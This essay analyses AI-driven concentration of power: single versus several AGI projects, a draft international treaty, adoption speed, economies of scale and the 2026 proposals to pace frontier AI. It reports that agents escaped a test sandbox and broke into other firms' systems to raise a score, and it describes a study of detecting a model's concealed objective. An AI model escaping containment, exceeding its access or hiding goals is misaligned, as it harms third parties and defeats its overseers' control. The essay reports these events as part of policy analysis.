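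A related argument is that people behave well partly because others can criticize them, refuse to deal with them or leave. A project that could overrule the whole world would no longer face this pressure, even if its founders meant well, and it would attract people who wanted that power. Wise rulers might still use the power kindly, but everyone else would depend on their goodwill. Several projects would preserve some outside pressure, provided they did not collude.

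Critics reply that each additional project adds another risk of global harm, like another draw from Bostrom's urn. Davidson answers that one responsible project might protect everyone by finding a reliable way to make AI safe and sharing it, or by producing evidence of danger that persuades the others to stop. The table shows how much the overall risk differs between these two views, assuming each project has an independent 5% chance of building dangerously misaligned AI.

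| Chance of general disaster | One project | Three projects | Five projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| If one failure ruins everyone | 5% | 14% | 23% |
| If one success protects everyone | 5% | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 3.2 million |

Projects that use similar methods will tend to fail together, which brings all these figures closer to 5%. For a discovery to protect everyone, companies would also have to share valuable secrets with competitors, and others would have to adopt a safer method even if it made their products worse. The critics doubt that either would happen, and think that attack will be easier than defence once AI can design weapons. Davidson accepts that the advantage could shift from defence to attack at that point.

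A single AI project that added a 10% chance of permanent tyranny would be no safer than three projects, even if one project's failure would ruin everyone. Nobody knows the real probabilities. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, but acknowledge that a higher estimate could change their conclusion. One of them later wrote that two projects were probably better than either one or six.

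Some people favour a single project because it might be slow, leaving more time for safety research. They point to nuclear fusion, where one reactor design received most public funding for decades and progress was disappointing. Others reply that fusion first needed better magnets and materials. If the concentration of funding was to blame, it slowed the field by leaving other designs underfunded, and an AI project that settled on one approach to safety might likewise neglect other approaches.

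### Shared and temporary control

In a note on world government, Forethought looks for a form of central control that would be less dangerous if it became permanent by accident. It favours a project led by several democratic governments, because the others could resist if one turned authoritarian, and because pressing for a fully global project might lead the United States to go ahead alone. Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join such a project. These reasons would make the project more attractive if world government were a serious possibility, but Forethought does not claim that they settle the matter.

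The note recommends fixed votes for each country, because if votes were allocated by population, a country could seize control by rapidly creating digital citizens. Fixed votes would eventually become unfair as populations changed, so the arrangement would also need an end date.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* turns these principles into a draft treaty. Its model is Intelsat, a consortium that governments formed in 1964 to run communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to chip-making. Members would agree not to train the most powerful models outside the project without its approval.

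The United States would have 52% of the votes and could settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would require two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The eight other founders would together have 15% of the votes, so all nine founders would have 67%, barely enough to reach the threshold without later members. The United States could therefore block any major decision but would need broad support to pass one.

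Physical safeguards would back up the votes. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, the founders' leaders would all have access to kill switches, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model. Such encryption can require several holders to combine their parts before anyone can use the model. These measures are harder to ignore than a vote, but a kill switch that any one leader could use would give each leader a new veto.

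The treaty would expire five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever came first, and a permanent agreement would replace it. Intelsat is a somewhat encouraging precedent, because a permanent agreement that reduced American control replaced its interim one in 1973. But satellites did not give the United States the means to dominate the other negotiating countries. Whoever controlled AGI when the treaty expired might not need to renegotiate, so the split model and foreign data centres would matter more than the expiry date.

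Countries outside the coalition would have reason to steal its AI or attack its data centres before the coalition could dominate them. Forethought therefore proposes giving these countries a share of the profits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty. It is unclear what would make such promises credible if no one could punish the coalition for breaking them. The proposal's author has also become less confident that an international project is desirable, partly because automated research may speed up AI less than expected and ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI safe.

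### Reasons power might stay dispersed

80,000 Hours accepts that AI may never reach the abilities these scenarios require, and that automated research may soon run into limits that let competitors catch up. It adds that voters, courts, the media and most powerful people would lose from extreme concentration of power and could resist it. It also notes that would-be dictators might hesitate to rely on AI that could turn against them.

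Only a few developers lead today, and Dai suspects that the economics of AGI favour concentration, but high costs alone do not limit the field to one project. Hadshar and Davidson point out that if revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of developing it, two projects can split the market and both make a profit. Governments could also require the leader to sell access to its AI cheaply, or to share older models with competitors.

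Rival states are another obstacle to centralization. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* questions the belief that whoever reaches AGI first wins a permanent advantage. Nuclear weapons make that belief harder to sustain, because a country with a surviving arsenal can still threaten a far more advanced opponent. Lonergan's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025) sees much hype in claims that AI will transform deterrence. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues instead that a large lead in AI could threaten the weaker side's ability to retaliate.

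Fear of concentration can also lead to policies that concentrate power. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that many proposed defences against superintelligence require more corporate and government power and would make society less resilient. He prefers to spread AI widely because he thinks restricting it would make any eventual shock more sudden. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by an AI safety researcher, accepts that concentration may be the default path but regards it as a choice, and doubts that centralized means can lead to a decentralized future. Wide access limits any one actor's advantage, but it would also give dangerous abilities to more people if defences were weak.

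*Counter-considerations on AI arms races* separates the premise that AI could give one superpower a decisive advantage from the conclusion that America must race. Doing the same with the scenarios shows which parts of them researchers could check.

| Premise | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|
| AI can replace soldiers and officials | How much government and military work AI does without human approval |
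| Automated research causes runaway progress | Whether more AI researchers speed up progress when computing power is fixed |
| A small lead grows and lasts | Changes in the number of months between leaders and followers |
| Hidden loyalties escape detection | Trials in which one team hides a goal in a model and others look for it |
| AI keeps the same goals as it learns | Long-running tests of systems that keep learning |

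Researchers have begun to study how to detect hidden loyalties in AI models. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model with a concealed objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. The result suggests that independent inspectors could catch some hidden goals if developers gave them enough access, though a developer with something to hide might refuse.

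Tests lasting a few years can't show that an institution would stay stable for a million years, but they could show that its AI drifts much sooner.

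## Arguments about faster coordination

Separate decisions can commit everybody to the same mistake, even without a world government or a single AI project. Leaded petrol spread to nearly every country this way, but it took decades. AI might cut the time for such a spread to months without making the harm appear any sooner.

### Spread against delay

Suppose 1% of the world takes up a new practice, and its harm appears three years later. If use doubles every year, 8% have adopted the practice by then, and the other 92% can still refuse it. If use doubles every five months, everyone has adopted it by the 34th month, about two months before the harm appears.

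If a practice starts with a share s of the world's population and doubles every T months, it will have reached a share of s × 2^(D/T), up to 100%, when its harm appears after D months. Going from 1% to everyone takes about 6.6 doublings, so if the harm takes three years to appear, some people will still be unexposed only if each doubling takes longer than about 5.4 months. Starting at 0.1% lowers that threshold only to about 3.6 months.

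Steady doubling is too simple a model, because growth slows as non-users become scarce. In the last column below, the ratio of users to non-users doubles instead.

| Doubling time | Exposed after three years, steady doubling | Exposed after three years, slowing growth |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 8% | 7% |
| 6 months | 64% | 39% |
| 5 months | 100% | 60% |
| 3 months | 100% | 98% |

Slowing growth leaves many more holdouts at five months but hardly any at three.

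Exposure also does not always lead to ruin. If adoption doubled steadily every five months, about 72% of the world would have adopted the practice in the final year. Most of those people could stop in time if the damage built up slowly. Fast spread is most dangerous when adoption itself is hard to undo, as when an organism is released into the wild or everyone stops teaching a skill.

Earlier detection helps as much as slower spread. If use doubles every five months but researchers find the harm after one year instead of three, only about 5% of the world is exposed. AI might well speed up such discoveries, for example by searching medical records for side effects. But it cannot speed up the discovery of every harm, because some take years to appear. Doctors could not see what diethylstilbestrol had done to the daughters of women who took it until those daughters grew up. People also need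 time to agree that a harm is real. If use doubles every year, two years of argument would raise the exposed share from 8% to 32%.

### Why AI might make organizations larger

Faster copying leaves the number of decision-makers unchanged, but Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argues that AI could reduce it through ordinary competition. Large companies can spread fixed costs over more sales, and merged monopolies can supply one another at cost. Their growth is limited because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than the number of people. Workers have their own interests, so managers must monitor them, and departments hide information from one another. If all the workers were copies of an AI that did what the chief executive intended, most of these costs would disappear.

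Suppose a company has fixed costs of 5,000 units, and every pair of workers costs it 1 unit in meetings, mistrust and misunderstanding. With 100 workers there are 4,950 pairs, and the total cost is 99.5 units per worker. This is the lowest cost per worker at any size; with 50 or 200 workers it is 124.5. If AI cuts the cost per pair to a hundredth, the best size rises to 1,000 workers. If the cost per pair falls to zero, the best size has no upper limit.

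Dai sees no reason, on efficiency alone, why copies of one AI should not run a whole economy. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* ends with the possibility that some countries will notice this, nationalize everything under one AI loyal to a leader or a small group, and outcompete countries that refuse.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, found the argument compelling if developers can build human-level AI that does what its overseers intend. But Shah pointed out that some coordination costs don't come from conflicting interests. In Shah's experience, large companies had difficulty coordinating because their plans were too complicated for any one person to understand, and loyal AI workers would still have to pass information around. In the example, if half the cost of each pair comes from conflicting interests and half from communication, removing the conflicts raises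 the best size only from 100 to about 141. Shah later became more convinced that conflicting interests are the larger cost. Dai remained somewhat unsure, partly because Hanson had said that people with identical values can still coordinate badly.

They also disagreed about politics. Shah expected competition law to keep restraining companies, and was more worried about a government that escapes its voters' control. Dai replied that governments limit companies partly because oversized ones are inefficient, so the limits might not survive if AI made large companies efficient. Many people in the West, for example, favoured central planning when the Soviet economy seemed to be winning. Shah answered that a country does not vanish because its economy is less efficient, but agreed that military competition would create real pressure to centralize.

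Progress since 2019 makes Dai's premise easier to picture. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. If every agent ran throughout, that is 880,000 hours of work, or about a year's work for 440 people. No company could hire, brief and dismiss 10,000 mathematicians in four days. It is unclear from these figures how much of the work the agents duplicated, which would bear on Shah's objection. Mathematics is unusually safe for fast group work because a computer can check a proof before anyone relies on it, which isn't possible for a new farming method or a new law.

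Disagreement among employees makes coordination harder, but it also helps organizations catch some of their mistakes. A company of loyal copies would have less of this check, a weakness that neither Dai nor Shah discussed.

### Protection through incompetence

In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson suggests that bad government may have protected competition in the past. He argues that most ancient governments ran only a small part of life because they were bad at running more. The exceptions tended to be places such as Egypt and China, where large irrigation works needed central management. Elsewhere, villages, clans and small businesses competed, and customs that worked badly tended to decline. On this view, nobody designed the dispersal of authority, and the invention of a better way to govern could end it.

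Hanson's own candidate is futarchy, a system in which voters choose a measurable goal and betting markets pick the policies most likely to achieve it. If futarchy worked as well as Hanson hopes, organizations could grow much larger. Places that gave it good goals would thrive, while those that gave it bad ones would decline faster than they could today. Hanson expects the successful places to win out in the long run, after a painful transition. This requires more than one place, because if a single world government chose a bad goal, there would be no successful places to replace it.

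Hanson warns in Overcoming Bias that a world futarchy told to preserve itself for as long as possible and keep its residents content might be very good at preventing rivals while humanity shrank comfortably towards extinction. He does not think existing forms of government could manage a whole world for long. One reader added that bodies such as the United Nations and the World Trade Organization are getting weaker. Futarchy has had only small trials, so the warning depends on a system that may not work at scale.

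China's famine also complicates the idea that incompetence protects people, because a state can become able to suppress alternatives long before it is able to choose well. Mao's government was bad at measuring harvests but good at stopping villagers from storing grain or leaving.

### Cultural drift

Hanson worries more about a mistake that no ruler causes. In the past, a group with damaging customs might starve or lose a war. Hanson argues that three changes have weakened this pressure. Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones and then into a single culture shared by the world's elites. Peace and wealth keep nearly every culture alive, whatever its customs. Activists change values quickly, for reasons unrelated to whether the new values help a society last. Hanson calls the result cultural drift and sees falling birth rates as its clearest symptom.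 If the decline continues, population and the economy will shrink, and innovation may stop.

In the terms of the earlier calculation, this would be a practice that spreads within a generation or two but whose harm takes a century to show. Hanson thinks the remaining check is that groups with many children, such as the Amish, slowly replace the rest.

Critics dispute most steps of this argument. Slavery lost favour in many places with few deaths, which shows that ideas can decline without their holders dying out, so selection among ideas may be faster than Hanson assumes. The internet also creates new subcultures, although their members still live under the same national laws. Many old customs were cruel or superstitious, and people may have converged on modern ones because they are better. Some critics doubt that the Amish could keep growing without the wealthier society around them. Hanson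 concedes that extending today's trends for centuries is naive, but thinks the result is more likely than any other specific scenario.

Birth rates are below replacement in countries as different as Italy, Iran and South Korea. A shared elite culture could explain this, but so could schooling, contraception and city life, which would lower birth rates even in cultures that never copied one another. The decline is also slow. In 2024 the United Nations projected that world population would peak in the 2080s at about 10.3 billion, which leaves several generations to respond. Cultural drift is therefore a plausible example of a widely shared error, but it is weak evidence that such an error is irreversible.

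### When only some people coordinate

More coordination is often an improvement if everyone takes part. But Buterin (2020), in *Coordination, good and bad*, points out that the benefits do not rise steadily as coordination increases, because a small group that coordinates can exploit everyone else. Suppose six of the ten regions agree to dump their waste on the other four. Each of the six gains 2 units and each of the four loses 5, so the world is 8 units worse off than if no regions had been able to agree.

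Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is therefore interested in making harmful agreements difficult. A secret ballot makes bribery harder because voters cannot prove how they voted. When a harmful group wins anyway, the others need a way to regroup without it. In early 2020 the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought the company behind Steem, a social network whose users' computers jointly kept its records. Several cryptocurrency exchanges then used their customers' coins to vote Sun's allies into control. Opponents copied the network without Sun's coins and carried on under the name Hive. This kind of exit is easy with software but impossible with a problem like carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, which everyone shares.

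*Coordination, Good and Bad* (2020) lists faster spread of information as one of the things that improve coordination. AI is likely to speed it up, but perhaps not equally for everyone. If three companies could negotiate and monitor a secret agreement in an afternoon while a hundred governments still took years to agree on a treaty, AI would help harmful agreements more than useful ones.

Buterin's later essay, *Balance of Power*, is about governments, businesses and mass movements that grow too strong. CryptoNewz's *Vitalik Calls for Decentralized Future to Prevent Societal Collapse* summarizes its central claim that the advantages of size now outweigh the forces that used to counter them. The argument is close to Dai's, but Buterin proposes remedies. Governments could force the owners of important technologies to share them more widely. Competitors could also build products that work with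 a dominant company's products without its permission, as makers of cheap ink cartridges do with printers.

Wider sharing prevents one company from deciding for everyone, but it also speeds up adoption. Compulsory sharing shortens the doubling time of adoption, so if the technology has a hidden flaw, more people are exposed to it. Buterin's second remedy avoids some of this danger because it lets people use something different from what the dominant company sells.

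### Acting together and refraining together

Whether coordination adds to the danger depends largely on what people agree to do. Agreeing to adopt a practice everywhere applies one decision in more places, but people can also agree to hold back, which can restore the delay that fast communication removed.

In the earlier example, use of a practice doubles every five months. If governments agreed that no more than 10% of the world could use it until three years had passed, use would reach that limit after about 17 months. If the practice proved harmful, 90% of the world would have escaped it. Otherwise growth would resume and everyone would have it after about 53 months instead of 33, so the agreement would have delayed something useful by up to 20 months. If countries with a fifth of the world's people refused to join, 28% of the world would be exposed instead of 10%, which is still far better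 than everyone. But if the harm crosses borders, a single country outside the agreement may be enough to undo its protection.

The Montreal Protocol, for instance, was an agreement to refrain. The distinction can blur, because refusing something can also do harm. A worldwide agreement to refrain from vaccination would extend a terrible decision to every country. Agreements to refrain also need inspectors and penalties, and whoever controls those could later use them to impose a policy.

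### The pacing proposals of 2026

In 2026, AI developers and governments made several proposals to slow AI development. On 28 July, employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) counts 1,324 signatories, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The blogger Zvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they asked for the means to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown.

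The signatories reasoned that competition prevents any company from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, the same problem the ten regions faced over CFCs. A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies' systems. The agents were trying to raise their test score, which suggests how little time a developer might have to notice a fault.

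The letter is an example of coordination to refrain, but it would not restore any delay until someone used the tools. The tools would have to include ways to verify that a rival had really stopped, because otherwise each company would have to take the others' word for it.

Companies can agree in principle very quickly. On 12 September, the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of Amodei's call for one, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). They also signed a voluntary accord at the White House that month. But eleven weeks after Amodei's call, VandeHei and Allen (2026) found no new laws and no real enforcement, as they report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. AI had not sped up the slow parts of cooperation, such as legislation and inspection.

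Amodei (2026) set out a more specific plan on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside the companies, and speed limits on AI that helps to build its successors. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for that work. He opposes a general pause because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, because AI will bring great benefits, and because he believes developers can make it safe.

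A wait slows development more when the rest of the work takes less time. The table shows how many model generations fit in a year if each generation must help build the next and no useful work happens during the wait.

| Time to build the next model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 2 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| One month | 12 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| One week | 52 | 17 | 5 | 4 |

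A 90-day wait would have little effect on slow development but prevent a runaway pace. If a flaw took a year to show, about four later generations might inherit it instead of 52. The real effect would be smaller, because developers could keep working with older models during the wait.

The 14-day column is included because Anthropic has adopted that wait for itself. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and the company has postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The gap is some evidence for the signatories' claim that a company cannot slow down much on its own.

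*We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four guardrails for Britain's proposed "Manchester Compact". Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants countries to agree on them in 2027, during Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check developers' work, and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

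Incident reports and outside checks would reveal faults sooner and spread the warning to other countries, but none of this sets a waiting period. In the network experiments, warnings and popular answers travelled along the same connections, whereas a reporting system could speed up only the warnings. The compact would do less about faults that no inspector knows how to find. Its principle that humans must always control AI is also so broad that governments could sign it without changing anything. The standards that Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish will matter more, although if every country relied on the same tests, every country would miss the same faults.

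### Who benefits from the rules

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. According to VandeHei and Allen, he argued that large developers can afford the fixed costs of compliance, while the many makers of small, specialized models cannot. A safety review costing $20 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion, and all the revenue of one that earns $20 million.

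Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. When Amodei first called for a slowdown, Anthropic was leading that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and it would keep its lead if every company paused for the same number of days.

These objections are more about who should write the rules than about whether a wait would reduce risk, since a rule can reduce risk and also enrich its sponsors. They matter to the brake hypothesis because rules that drove out small developers would leave fewer independent decision-makers. Governments could exempt models below a certain level of ability, which would preserve variety and answer much of Sacks's complaint. But safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and modify, and an exemption would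 free those models from the rules.

### A pause as a shared mistake

If every developer stopped at once and stopping was a mistake, they would all have made it. Improve the News presents a version of this argument in which a pause increases the danger because people learn to defend against misuse by working with real systems. Rivals who ignored the pause would also gain ground. Chinese open-weight models are only months behind, so a year's pause by American companies alone could let Chinese developers take the lead.

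Delay also leads to more deaths if AI would have prevented them. If advanced AI would find treatments that save a million people a year, postponing them by 90 days would mean about 250,000 preventable deaths. On a simple count of lives, the delay would still be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of killing all 8.2 billion people by more than about one in 33,000. Nobody knows how many lives AI would save or how much a delay would lower the risk, and anyone who values future generations would accept the delay for a much smaller reduction.

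A universal pause also leaves nobody outside it to compare with. If no disaster followed, supporters would credit the pause and critics would say there had never been any danger. Developers could recover some of the lost variety by trying different safety methods while they waited.

A pause is easier to reverse than most mistakes, provided the regions that agreed to it can end it. If it continues until all ten regions vote to lift it, any one of them can make it permanent, and if it lapses unless all ten vote to renew it, any one of them can end it too soon. Renewal by six of the ten would avoid both vetoes, but the four that lost the vote would have to accept the result.
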